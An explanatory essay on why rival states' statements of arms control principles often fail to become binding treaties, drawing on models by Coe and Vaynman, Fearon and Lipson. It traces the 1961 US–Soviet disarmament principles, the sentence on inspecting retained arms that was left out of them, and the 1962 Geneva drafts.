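# Why agreed arms control principles between rivals often fail to become binding treaties

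## Declarations, treaties and why rivals struggle to move from one to the other

Arms control is the limiting of weapons and armed forces by agreement between states. These agreements range from a few sentences that two leaders read out at a summit to treaties with long annexes on inspection. Rivals often begin with a short statement of principles, in which governments declare their aims without accepting a legal duty to pursue them, and leave the details to later talks. Those talks may or may not lead to a binding treaty, a written agreement that creates duties under international law once the parties have consented to it and it has entered into force. In September 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on eight principles for general and complete disarmament, the abolition of all national armed forces and weapons beyond what internal order requires. No treaty followed, although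 the same two governments concluded a treaty on nuclear testing in 1963 and agreements limiting missiles in 1972. More recent statements by the United States and China about artificial intelligence (AI) raise the same question of what, if anything, comes after a declaration.

### From a declaration to a legal duty

A treaty takes effect in steps. Negotiators settle a text, and representatives of each state sign it. In most major arms control treaties, signature confirms the text and shows an intention to go further, but does not yet bind the state to the limits, although a signatory should not act to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. A state accepts the legal duties when it consents to be bound. For large treaties it usually does so by ratification, a formal notice to the other parties that governments tend to give only after approval at home. In the United States, the president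 needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present. The duties apply once the treaty enters into force, on a condition the treaty sets, such as an exchange of documents or a minimum number of ratifications. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies these rules, opened for signature in May 1969 but did not enter into force until January 1980, after thirty-five states had ratified it.

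Governments can issue a statement of principles on the day they agree on it, without asking a legislature. Dropping it later can damage their reputation but usually doesn't break the law. The line between declarations and treaties is not always clear, however. The political scientist Charles Lipson noted in *Why are some international agreements informal?* (1991) that international law treats virtually all commitments between states as binding, including oral ones. A treaty can also influence what states do without ever becoming law. The US Senate never approved SALT II, a 1979 treaty with the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons. But in 1981 the State Department announced that the United States "would not undercut" it if the Soviets showed the same restraint, and the United States stayed within the treaty's overall ceilings until late 1986.

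Four more terms concern the content of agreements. Verification is how one party checks whether another is keeping an agreement, for instance by counting the warships in its yards. On-site inspection is verification by people who enter the other party's territory or facilities, such as inspectors at the gate of a missile factory. National technical means are ways of verifying from outside the other party's territory, using satellites, seismographs and similar instruments. Satellite photographs of missile silos are the standard example. Sequencing is the order and timing of cuts, inspections and other steps. For example, a Soviet proposal to the United Nations in 1959 would have allowed more intrusive inspection as disarmament advanced through its stages.

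### Inspection that reveals too much

If two rivals could foresee the outcome of an arms race, they could agree to it at the start and save the money they would have spent racing. Many scholars attribute the failure to do so to fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this explanation incomplete, because a state can remove the fear by admitting enough inspectors. They propose that states refuse because of a transparency–security trade-off, in which inspections thorough enough to reveal cheating may also reveal military weaknesses.

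Their model has two states, A and B, which divide a disputed prize in each of infinitely many periods. A begins each period by either offering B a share or taking a costly action, such as war, limited strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up. B chooses whether to allow monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If B accepts, it then decides whether to spend a sum *k* on arming, which succeeds with probability λ. Success becomes public at once, and A must offer B more from then on. If the attempt has not yet succeeded, A detects it with probability τ. Monitoring raises τ, and it may also improve A's prospects in a war or an arms race, because inspectors also see things they were not sent to inspect.

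Without a deal B arms, A may respond, and both pay. Under a deal B refrains, and A rewards it with a larger share for as long as A sees no cheating. If B stays closed to inspectors, such a deal is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

Here *S* is what the two sides save by avoiding arms and conflict, so it is the most that A can offer B as a reward. The term in square brackets is the probability that cheating is revealed, either because it succeeds or because A detects it. *G* is how much better off B would be if newly armed than if punished, and δ, a number below 1, is the weight both sides give to the next period. The left side is the reward B risks losing by cheating, and the right side is its temptation to cheat.

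Better monitoring raises only the left side, so the inequality sets a minimum level of monitoring, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. Their security requirement sets a maximum, because inspections must not reveal so much to A that it would do better by attacking or out-arming B than by keeping the deal. If satellites and spies already provide the minimum, the two states can sign a deal without inspectors. Otherwise, they need inspectors whose access falls between the two limits. If the minimum exceeds the maximum, no deal is possible.

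A simplified example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose a deal saves two rivals, A and B, a total of 70 units, which they can split in any way. B would gain 100 units by cheating if inspectors missed it and nothing if they caught it. If inspectors catch cheating with probability *p*, B needs a share of at least 100 × (1 − *p*) to stay honest. A could gain 80 × *p* by breaking the deal and using what the inspectors learned, so A needs a share of at least 80 × *p* to keep the deal.

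| Chance of catching cheating | Share B needs | Share A needs | Total needed | Available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 70 |
| 50% | 50 | 40 | 90 | 70 |
| 75% | 25 | 60 | 85 | 70 |
| 100% | 0 | 80 | 80 | 70 |

None of the rows works, and neither would any other level of inspection. If the negotiators redesign the inspections so that A learns much less and could gain only 20 × *p*, a deal becomes possible even though the temptation to cheat is unchanged. At a 50 per cent chance of detection, B needs 50 and A needs 10, which leaves 10 to spare.

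Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three groups of cases. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that both concealed the weapons programmes and protected him. At the time, the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in open yards where spies could count them, but failed to limit air and land forces. Britain resisted the inspections that France demanded, partly because they would have revealed how depleted British stocks were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

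Both superpowers understood the problem during the Cold War. In a 1951 estimate quoted in the appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the CIA warned that freer inspection would make Soviet concealment harder and American disclosures more likely. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made the point by telling the US envoy Averell Harriman that a mouse let into a room with a piece of cheese will take it. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) retells the exchange as a case of distrust, since no American promise could assure Moscow that inspectors would not spy.

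The most useful Cold War evidence comes from two pairs of negotiations, each a failure followed by a success. A proposed freeze on missiles and bombers failed in 1964, but the SALT I agreements on missiles and missile defences succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made launchers far easier to count. Talks on intermediate-range missiles stalled in the early 1980s over American demands for inspection "anytime, anywhere", which Washington itself came to regard as too revealing. They succeeded in 1987 with narrower inspections, including a sensor at one factory that could recognise a banned missile without disclosing the design of permitted ones. Neither pair isolates the effect of inspection. The Soviet Union also opposed the 1964 freeze because it was behind in numbers, according to the appendix, and by 1987 it had a new leader in Mikhail Gorbachev. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms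 races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, which shows that the cases matter but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

The most serious objection is that a government may not want the limit at all, in which case its complaints about inspection are an excuse. Fearon cites the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who concluded that most American officials in the 1950s preferred an unrestrained arms race to any agreement they could imagine reaching with Moscow. Fearon also finds that when the US military objected to SALT I over monitoring, this was often a pretext and it actually disliked the terms. Governments pursue several purposes at once in these talks, and *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) includes advantage over the other side among them, along with disarmament and stability. *Obstacles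 to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger 2024) likewise treats enforcing an agreement as a problem that arises only after others.

If each government expects to come out ahead in an arms race, there may be no treaty that both prefer to racing, however much inspectors are allowed to see. Coe and Vaynman argue that even a government that seeks superiority should prefer a treaty that ratifies its lead, because that costs less than racing. But their argument assumes that the two sides broadly agree on how the race would end. In their model, everything is common knowledge except one side's secret arming.

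### Long-lasting terms and hard bargaining

Fearon separates two problems that scholars had tended to merge. States must first choose one agreement from the many that would benefit them all, and this choice matters because the terms last. They face the problem of enforcing the agreement only after they have chosen it.

In his model two states can pick either of two deals. Each prefers a different one, and both prefer either deal to none. While they hold out, both pay the cost of having no agreement, and the first to give way concedes the better deal to the other. Afterwards they enter a long relationship in which each could cheat for a short-term gain and the other could answer by ending cooperation. The threat works better when the states care more about the future, when they detect violations sooner, and when cheating pays less. This much was familiar. Fearon's addition is that caring about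 the future also raises the value of winning the argument over terms. If the dispute does not end at once, the average wait for an agreement is

*T* = (*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)])

where *x* − *y* is the yearly difference between the better and the worse deal, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two states' yearly costs of having no agreement, and *r* is the rate at which they discount the future. As *r* shrinks, the wait grows without limit.

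In Fearon's illustration, each state would gain 5 units a year from the deal it likes less and 6 from the one it likes more. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, the average wait for agreement is one year, and the chance of agreement within a year is about 63 per cent. The same formula gives an average wait of two years and a 39 per cent chance of agreement within a year at a rate of 5 per cent, and an average wait of ten years at a rate of 1 per cent. These figures are for the slowest of several possible patterns of bargaining. Still, the longer wait at lower discount rates runs against the common belief that states with a long future together should find agreement easier. It also implies that a temporary agreement should be quicker to conclude than a permanent one on the same subject.

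In a June 1955 memorandum, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. In Fearon's reading, Dulles saw the arms race as costly and an eventual settlement as desirable, but was waiting for better terms. Evangelista instead describes US officials of the period as unwilling to agree to anything. The diplomatic record will not always show which account is right, because a government that wants better terms may reject the same proposals as one that wants no agreement.

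The result depends heavily on the assumption that only two deals are possible. Real negotiators can compromise, and arms talks often involve quantities they can adjust, such as the number of missiles or inspections per year. In standard models where both sides know each other's interests and can propose any compromise, they typically settle at once. Fearon concedes that bargaining theory gives no clear answer for the more realistic case where each side is unsure of the other's limits. Long delays remain possible in that case, because holding out is a way to prove that one's limits are real. He also points out that making a new offer can be difficult for a government whose own ministries must first agree on it. His account is therefore most convincing where the parties accepted that they could verify compliance but still spent years disputing who should make concessions.

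Fearon writes that when governments expect no agreement to be enforceable, they may hold no talks, talk about how to make monitoring work, or "commit" to vague agreements for various political purposes. A declaration of principles can therefore be a first step towards a treaty or a substitute for one that nobody expects, and the two may look identical when published.

### Informality as a choice

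Lipson explains why governments might choose an informal agreement over a treaty, whereas the two explanations so far treat the missing treaty as a loss. He calls informal agreements the most common form of international cooperation. A state that signs a treaty stakes its reputation on a visible promise, which makes the promise more credible but also harder to revise or abandon. Governments that want to move quickly or quietly, avoid a fight over ratification, or keep the option of changing their minds have reason to prefer an informal agreement.

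Informal agreements can cover major matters. The United States and the Soviet Union ended the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 with one, and part of the bargain, the removal of American missiles from Turkey, was secret. Treaties can also be slow. Lipson cites the American arms control official Kenneth Adelman, who counted eight years to complete the 1963 test ban, more than three for the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, and seven for SALT II, which then failed in the Senate. Outside the military field, the United States and the European Community gave up the idea of a treaty on competition policy around 1991 because it would have needed the approval of Congress and every member state. They turned to regular meetings and exchanges of information instead, and if these achieved what the treaty was meant to, it would be odd to call the outcome a failure.

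Lipson's explanation can be made to fit almost any outcome after the event, because when talks collapse one can always say that the parties preferred flexibility. Informal texts can also hide the absence of agreement. In 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles Agreement, a vague statement on how the superpowers should conduct their relations. It wrongly suggested that Washington accepted Soviet views on peaceful coexistence and on competition in other regions, and the political scientist Alexander George called those parts of it a "pseudoagreement". Lipson's explanation therefore needs evidence from before the outcome that the governments wanted an informal arrangement and then behaved as it required. The 1961 principles do not fit the explanation easily, since the two powers offered them as the basis for negotiating a disarmament programme, and by that standard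 the lack of a treaty was a failure.

### What a small number of cases can show

No dataset appears to track statements of principles over time and record which became treaties. Political scientists have built large collections of agreements, and *What's left out and why?*, by Barbara Koremenos, uses one to study when states write punishments for violations into formal agreements and when they leave them informal. But these collections generally start from finished texts, so they omit principles that never led to an agreement. The claim that agreed principles often fail to become treaties therefore rests on individual cases, which are not enough to estimate a percentage.

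The choice of cases can decide how a study explains the failure of arms control talks. American and Soviet negotiators quarrelled for years over inspections for a nuclear test ban, but in 1963 they signed a treaty that covered only the tests each side could detect from outside. A great many failed disarmament talks also involved quarrels over inspection, and someone who read only the records of those talks might conclude that such quarrels prevent treaties. Comparing them with the test ban talks shows that the test ban negotiators reached a treaty because they could drop the part of the subject that needed inspectors.

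Fearon points out that studying only serious negotiations gives a biased picture, because governments rarely put serious effort into negotiating agreements they expect to be unenforceable. Such studies will find few worries about enforcement and many about terms. He recommends following a whole subject, such as US–Soviet arms control, over a long period, including years without serious talks. The same bias affects treaties that succeed. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, whose work Fearon discusses, argue that states promise only what they think they can enforce. A principle may become law quickly because the parties resolved a hard dispute, or because the treaty banned something they had no plans to do. Any comparison has to record how much each treaty required of its parties, as well as whether and how soon it entered into force.

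## The 1961 US–Soviet disarmament principles and the sentence left out

### Disarmament talks from 1959 to June 1961

On 18 September 1959 Nikita Khrushchev proposed to the UN General Assembly that all states abolish their armed forces within four years. Two months later the Assembly adopted resolution 1378, which endorsed general and complete disarmament as a goal but left the method to later talks. A Ten Nation committee, with five members from each alliance, began those talks in Geneva. It met from 15 March to 29 April 1960 and again from 7 to 27 June (Clemens and Griffiths, *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament*, 1965). Between the two sessions, a summit in Paris collapsed after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane. On 27 June the Soviet Union walked out, which left the two sides with no place to negotiate.

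The two sides also disagreed about verification, which diplomats then usually called "control". In early 1955, the Western governments wanted inspectors in position before each stage of disarmament began, and wanted the next stage to begin only after the inspecting body had reported (Clemens and Griffiths). The Soviet government wanted inspectors to arrive as each stage began, and wanted the stages to follow a fixed timetable of six to twelve months each. In May 1955 it also acknowledged that a government could hide nuclear weapons from inspectors. Finkelstein (1962), in *Arms inspection*, describes the Soviet position with the slogan "no more control than there is disarmament". The Western slogan was no more disarmament than there is control.

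John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961 and chose John McCloy, a lawyer and banker who had been US High Commissioner in occupied Germany, as his disarmament adviser. McCloy's Soviet counterpart was Valerian Zorin, the representative at the United Nations. On 30 March the two governments told the General Assembly that they would exchange views on disarmament and on a body in which to resume negotiations. McCloy met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, the same day. According to a report in State Department records, a Polish diplomat later told an American contact that Gromyko had come away believing the United States was launching a serious effort. Zorin, who was also there, had remarked that McCloy's suggested first steps were not new.

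When the talks opened in Washington on 19 June, McCloy wanted to settle which countries would negotiate and agree on a short statement to guide them, but Zorin wanted to discuss disarmament itself first. McCloy's two-paragraph opening draft, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 5919 to certain diplomatic missions, June 19*, gave the negotiators the task of seeking the "widest possible area of agreement" on measures leading to "controlled universal disarmament". He also offered a choice of forums: the old Ten Nation committee, the same committee with a chairman from another country, the committee enlarged by ten states, or the UN Disarmament Commission.

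The Americans had a practical reason to avoid details, since they had not finished their own disarmament plan. NATO's *Summary record of a restricted meeting of the Council* (1961) shows that on 23 June the US representative told the allies that Washington would not negotiate on specific plans until it was ready. He thought Moscow wanted to draw the United States into two-power bargaining and make the Soviet version of general and complete disarmament the only basis for a wider conference.

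By the last Washington session, on 30 June, the dispute had become more specific. McCloy accepted that negotiators could work on a single treaty for total disarmament, but wanted to carry out smaller measures as soon as the parties agreed on them. Zorin did not exclude such measures, but he suspected they would distract from the treaty and bring "control over armaments", according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 5878 to Certain Diplomatic Missions, June 30*. He also asked why the United States, if it accepted time limits for separate measures, would not add them up to set a limit for the whole programme.

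### Khrushchev and McCloy on what inspectors could see

The talks moved to Moscow on 17 July, and on 26 July McCloy met Khrushchev on the Black Sea coast. They talked for almost twelve hours over two days. Khrushchev intended to sign a peace treaty with East Germany that would end Western occupation rights in West Berlin. In the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 308 from Moscow, July 28*, McCloy estimated that Berlin took up ninety per cent of the conversation.

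In the talks on a nuclear test ban, Khrushchev's government was demanding a "troika", a three-member executive representing Western, communist and neutral countries. He had concluded from the UN's conduct in the Congo that no single official could be impartial. On the first evening, he told McCloy he would drop this demand under an agreement on general and complete disarmament, according to the Soviet notes of the meeting, *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (Usachev and Sukhodrev, 1961). He said there would be no veto and no forbidden territory, and inspectors could enter every factory and scientific institution. When McCloy asked whether he meant only at the end of the process, Khrushchev answered, "No, in the process of disarmament."

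This was a change from a few weeks earlier. In June, according to a memorandum published by the U.S. State Department, a US diplomat in New York had reported a blunt Soviet statement that international controls without a veto were impossible before general and complete disarmament. McCloy called the new offer interesting and said he would have to think about it. He then explained why free access to the places where weapons were destroyed would still not be enough.

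Inspectors who watch a country destroy weapons learn how many it destroyed, but they cannot calculate how many remain unless they also know how many it had at the start. Suppose a country declares 1,000 missiles and destroys 300 in front of inspectors. If the declaration was true, 700 remain. If the country began with 1,200, then 900 remain, but the inspectors have seen the same 300 destroyed. New production causes a similar problem. McCloy gave the example of a country that closes three weapons factories under an agreement and opens three others elsewhere.

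Khrushchev replied that nobody could find out how many bombs a country had hidden. McCloy said this was exactly the problem. Khrushchev proposed destroying the missiles, aircraft, launch pads and bases, which he said would make any hidden bombs useless. McCloy thought a government could also hide launchers in forests or mountains. He added that once countries had disarmed, a single nuclear bomb would have enormous importance. By his reasoning, accurate knowledge of the remaining weapons would matter more as disarmament advanced, because the other side would have fewer weapons to counter each hidden one.

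Khrushchev had read a speech in which Kennedy asked for more soldiers and weapons because of Berlin, and on the second day he called it an ultimatum. He still explained how he thought inspection should work. In Usachev and Sukhodrev (1961), *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy*, he argues that inspecting all countries before disarming them would be "nothing other than intelligence". He said each stage should have its own inspection to confirm that everyone had made the cuts for that stage, and inspectors should not look at weapons due to be cut later. Permanent inspection of everything would begin once disarmament was complete.

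Khrushchev also justified this order by saying that the Americans might lose interest in disarming if they saw what the Soviet Union had. The English translation is unclear about whose forces he expected to turn out smaller than the Americans had thought. He was probably worried about exposing Soviet weakness, because the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than many Americans then believed. An early count would have shown this, which is the danger at the centre of the transparency–security trade-off. He would accept inspectors at railway junctions, main roads, ports and airfields to guard against surprise attack, but he would not admit anyone to Soviet missile sites while the United States kept bases on foreign territory.

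Khrushchev's first-day offer was therefore narrower than it had sounded. He would let inspectors go wherever they needed to check the cuts of a given stage, while McCloy wanted them to check the remaining weapons as well. These are Soviet notes of a negotiation, so they don't prove what Khrushchev privately believed. Still, he made the same argument in private that Soviet diplomats made in public, which counts against the view that it was only propaganda. Finkelstein also points out that Soviet military strength depended on secrecy much more than Western strength did.

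### From the Soviet draft to the New York talks

At the end of the second day, Khrushchev told McCloy that Zorin would hand over a Soviet draft of the principles on the flight back. The US embassy in Moscow saw at once that the draft strengthened the Soviet position, because Washington had been blaming Moscow for refusing to discuss principles. The embassy proposed amendments in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 305 from Moscow, July 28*, but thought agreement unlikely. Secretary of State Dean Rusk preferred a pause, partly so that McCloy could report to Kennedy on the meeting with Khrushchev and the US could consult its allies, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks. On 29 July McCloy proposed a recess until 10 August, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 333 from Moscow, July 29*.

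The recess lasted until 6 September. On 13 August East Germany closed the border in Berlin and began building the Wall. At the end of the month the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear tests, which both powers had suspended in 1958, and it exploded the first device on 1 September. Kennedy ordered a return to underground testing four days later.

Rusk sent his negotiators a new American draft on 2 September but told them, in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 428 to USUN, September 2*, to make no unnecessary concessions. He wrote that an agreement on principles while the Berlin crisis and Soviet testing were under way would confuse the public and be "a sham rather than reality". He continued the talks because he thought that willingness to talk would preserve America's "posture of reasonableness" and that the Soviet Union was in a weak position with world opinion. The Americans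 presented a further draft on 14 September, and by 18 September Zorin had accepted all but one sentence.

### The eight principles

The *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations* (Zorin and Stevenson, 1961) set out eight principles that the US and Soviet governments recommended as the basis for negotiations among many states. Zorin and Adlai Stevenson, the US representative at the United Nations, sent it to the General Assembly on 20 September 1961. In a covering report, the governments admitted they had not agreed on which countries should take part.

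| Principle | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | The goal is a programme for general and complete disarmament, along with reliable ways to settle disputes and keep the peace. |
| 2 | States keep only the non-nuclear arms and forces they need for internal order, and provide agreed manpower for a UN peace force. |
| 3 | States disband their armed forces, close military bases and schools, eliminate weapons of mass destruction and the means of delivering them, and end military spending. |
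| 4 | Disarmament proceeds in stages with time limits, and a review comes before each new stage. |
| 5 | No state or group of states gains a military advantage at any stage. |
| 6 | Strict international control lasts from beginning to end, and inspectors have unrestricted access without a veto. |
| 7 | States strengthen the institutions that keep the peace, including a UN force able to deter or suppress the illegal use of arms. |
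| 8 | States seek the widest agreement as early as possible, and may carry out early measures that form part of the whole programme. |

The United States made its clearest concession on the overall aim. McCloy had proposed "universal" disarmament in June, and the embassy's amendments in July struck out "general and complete" in several places, but those words describe the goal in the final text. The governments also reaffirmed the whole of resolution 1378 in the preamble, although McCloy had expressed reservations in July about recalling its language on the primacy of general and complete disarmament. The Soviet Union conceded on early measures. Principle 8 allows states to carry out partial steps before they have agreed on the rest, and its wording is almost identical to a paragraph that the US embassy drafted on 28 July.

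Principle 4 requires states to carry out each measure and each stage within a specified time. They move to the next stage only after a review and a decision that states have carried out the previous measures, that inspectors have verified this, and that any further inspection arrangements are ready where appropriate. This was a considerable Soviet concession compared with the positions of 1955, because the process would no longer move forward automatically on a fixed timetable. In return, the United States accepted time limits for whole stages as well as for single measures, but Zorin did not get the limit for the entire programme that he had asked about in June.

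The principle does not specify which body would decide or what majority it would need. If every major power had to agree, any of them could halt disarmament by disputing the results of the review. If a majority could decide, a power might have to begin new cuts while it still believed its rival was cheating. The Soviet promise to give up the veto did not settle this, because the words "without veto" in the final text apply only to inspectors' access.

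Principle 5 required all measures to be balanced so that no state or group of states gained a military advantage at any stage and security was equal for all. McCloy had told Khrushchev that this was the main thing and that they could argue about the stages. But equal cuts affect countries differently when their forces and geography differ. Khrushchev wanted to begin by withdrawing troops from foreign territory, which he said would not reduce military potential. The United States, whose allies in Europe and Asia lay across an ocean, would have lost much of its ability to defend them. Inspection raised the same problem. An American official could argue that hidden Soviet weapons would upset the balance, while a Soviet official could reply that inspectors who counted missile sites would also upset it by showing the United States where to aim. The principle gave no way to choose between these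 arguments.

The two governments came closest to a common position on inspection in Principle 6. They agreed that all disarmament should take place under strict international control "from beginning to end", with firm assurance that everyone was honouring their obligations. An International Disarmament Organization, with all parties as members, would carry out inspections within the United Nations. The organization and its inspectors would have "unrestricted access without veto to all places as ..." for effective verification. In 1955 the Soviet government had offered access only to specified sites and only within the limits of the inspectors' functions.

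The negotiators made small but important changes to the rest of the principle. In the Soviet draft of July, control was to "correspond to the extent, scope and nature" of the disarmament measures, so a small cut would justify only a small inspection. The US embassy proposed that control should instead depend on what was needed to verify the measures. A small cut might then require a large inspection, if that was the only way to verify it. The embassy also proposed replacing "under the conditions" of general and complete disarmament with "during and after the implementation" of it, so that thorough control could begin before disarmament was complete. Both changes appear in the final text, slightly reworded.

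The Soviet side could still defend its position using the agreed text, which makes the nature and extent of control depend on the requirements for verifying "the disarmament measures being carried out in each stage". To verify the destruction of 300 missiles, inspectors need to watch 300 missiles being destroyed, but to verify a reduction to 700, they need to count the 700 and search for others. The text does not show which kind of measure the two governments meant.

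### The omitted sentence

The sentence that Zorin rejected would have removed this ambiguity. It came at the end of principle 6 and required verification both that states made the agreed cuts and that the arms they kept stayed within agreed levels at every stage. In effect, it put McCloy's arithmetic into the statement. The legible parts of the draft that Rusk sent on 2 September contain no such sentence, so the Americans may have added it over the next twelve days.

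On 18 September, McCloy and Arthur Dean, the chief US negotiator at the test ban talks, recommended that Kennedy give up the sentence. In their *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*, they worried about how a refusal would look. The stated US purpose in the talks was to reach agreement, and the Soviet Union had now accepted an entire American text except for that sentence. A refusal would suggest that Washington was looking for an excuse. It would also seem artificial, because the United States had previously been ready to begin substantive negotiations without any agreed principles.

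They also saw some benefits. The remaining text included much that helped the United States and nothing that contradicted the American position. Agreement would break what they called the "Soviet monopoly on general and complete disarmament" and give the idea an American character. The Soviet side had also agreed that both governments could reserve the question of retained arms for later without prejudice to either position.

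McCloy and Dean proposed four ways to protect the American demand. The United States would publish a memorandum on the subject that it had already given the Soviets. McCloy would restate the demand in a formal letter to Zorin. The forthcoming American disarmament plan would include it, and US officials would repeat it during the UN debate. They also hoped to get milder replacement wording, but the published text contains none.

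Rusk telephoned McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, on the afternoon of 19 September. He said he could live with the proposal. But he said officials would have to explain it carefully to the press, since "it is not a disarmament agreement or plan". It was a statement of principles that both governments would take fully into account in later negotiations.

McCloy and Zorin exchanged their letters on 20 September, and the United Nations circulated them as document A/4880. McCloy quoted the omitted sentence and said that the United States had not changed its view. Zorin replied that the Soviet Union supported strict control over disarmament but regarded control over the arms that states kept as a form of espionage and would not accept it. Together, the letters and the eight principles showed that the two governments had not agreed on control over retained arms.

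### Whether the United States should have held out

The case for accepting the shorter text is that if the Americans had insisted on the sentence, they would probably have ended up with the same dispute and no agreed principles. They would also have lost the Soviet commitments on verified transitions and on access without a veto, which later negotiators could at least quote. Khrushchev had rejected early inspection of Soviet forces in July, for reasons unrelated to the wording of a declaration. By September relations were worse, and nothing suggests that another week of drafting would have changed his mind. By accepting the text, the two governments removed one obstacle to new talks, and the Eighteen Nation Committee began work in Geneva the following March.

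McCloy and Dean worried most that people would think the agreement meant more than it did. They wanted officials to tell the press that it was a limited step and that disarmament was not "just around the corner". NZPA-Reuter's *Agreement On Aim Of Arms Talks* soon reported that diplomats regarded the statement as a major breakthrough, but it also reported that the two powers could not agree on how to resume negotiations or who should take part.

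A more serious weakness was that their four safeguards protected the American position but did not help settle the question of retained arms. The two governments did not set a date for returning to the issue or assign it to a committee of experts. They could have listed it in the joint statement as the first issue for negotiators, though Zorin might have refused that as well. McCloy and Dean were right that the agreed text did not contradict American policy, but it did not contradict Soviet policy on retained arms either, so neither side had to reconsider its position before the next round.

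A year later, Finkelstein doubted the value of showing how close the two sides had come, because their main differences lay in the language they had not reconciled or in what they left unsaid. The eight principles support his view. The two governments had agreed on nearly every point, but the remaining one determined whether verification could show how many weapons a country still had. Without that knowledge, neither government could judge whether a stage was balanced or whether it was safe to begin the next one.

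Inspection may also have been partly an excuse. Finkelstein thought both powers might at times in the previous decade have chosen to argue about it because they were not ready to bargain over weapons. He cites the British disarmament campaigner Philip Noel-Baker, who found that the main disagreements in 1952, and again from 1954 to 1957, were about the size and kind of reductions. The 1961 principles contain no figures for troops or missiles and no length for any stage, so McCloy and Zorin never found out whether their governments could agree on actual cuts. Even if the Soviet Union had conceded on the sentence, the two governments would still have had to negotiate these terms. Rusk's description of an agreement as a "sham" also shows that at least one government was negotiating partly for appearances.

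These doubts make it uncertain that the omitted sentence alone prevented a treaty, but the dispute over it was real, since each side had a military reason for its position. The Soviet Union wanted to hide the size of its forces, and the United States wanted them counted. In the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, the Joint Chiefs later warned that disarmament without full verification of retained arms would endanger national security. On 25 September 1961, five days after the joint statement, the United States published its own disarmament plan and restated the omitted demand in the preamble.

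## The Geneva dispute over inspecting the weapons each side kept, 1962

### The Eighteen Nation Committee

The Eighteen Nation Committee first met in Geneva on 14 March 1962. Seventeen states took part, because France stayed away. The United States attended with its allies Britain, Canada and Italy, and the Soviet Union with its allies Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt) belonged to neither alliance. Including these eight states was the main change from the Ten Nation committee of 1960, which had only members of the two alliances.

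The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Communication dated 31 May 1962 from the Co-Chairmen of the Conference* (1962) sets out the committee's working rules. The American and Soviet representatives were permanent co-chairmen, and all members took turns chairing the daily meetings. The committee met in private and normally released a full record two weeks later. The full committee worked on a disarmament treaty, while the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union formed a subcommittee on nuclear testing. By 1 June the full committee had met 46 times. Its members had agreed to consider every proposal against the 1961 principles, but those principles left open whether inspectors could count the weapons a state kept. The negotiators now had to answer that question in treaty articles.

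### Inspection in the two drafts

The Soviet Union submitted a draft treaty on 15 March, and the United States submitted an outline of one on 18 April. The American text is in the United Nations' *Question of General and Complete Disarmament* (1962). Both plans would have created the International Disarmament Organization that the 1961 principles called for, but its inspectors would have had different duties under each.

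In the first stage of the Soviet plan, states would destroy all their missiles, along with all the aircraft, warships and artillery that could deliver nuclear weapons. Article 2 required each disarmament measure to come with the control needed to verify "that measure". Under the article on troops, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union would each reduce their forces to 1.7 million people, and inspectors would go to the places where units disbanded and where their weapons were destroyed. The article did not provide for inspectors to count the troops who remained.

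The American plan would cut each type of major weapon by 30 per cent over three years in the first stage. Each year states would take a tenth of their original stock to depots, where inspectors would watch them destroy the weapons or convert them to peaceful uses. Inspectors would also have to provide assurance that "retained armaments did not exceed agreed levels". The two governments had left a sentence with this demand out of the 1961 principles, but the United States now included the demand in both the opening principles of its outline and the rules for each kind of weapon.

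| Subject | Soviet draft, 15 March | US outline, 18 April |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles and bombers | Inspectors verify the destruction of the whole stock in the first stage | Inspectors verify the destruction of 30 per cent in the first stage and check that the rest stays within limits |
| Troops | Inspectors go to places where units disband | Inspectors verify the cuts and check the size of the remaining forces |
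| Arms factories | Inspectors verify that plants close or convert | Inspectors visit declared plants and look for undeclared ones |
| Nuclear materials | Inspectors may enter any enterprise that mines or uses them, from the second stage | Inspectors check declared plants and look for undeclared ones, from the first stage |
| Territory | Access follows each disarmament measure | Access may spread zone by zone until it covers the whole country |
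| After disarmament | Permanent supervision | Permanent supervision |

The Soviet draft allowed several kinds of inspection. Financial inspectors would have had free access to the central records of military budget cuts, and other teams would have examined every space rocket before launch. States would also have declared their forces, weapons and military production to the extent each stage's measures required. But the draft gave inspectors no clear right to check the part of a force that a state kept.

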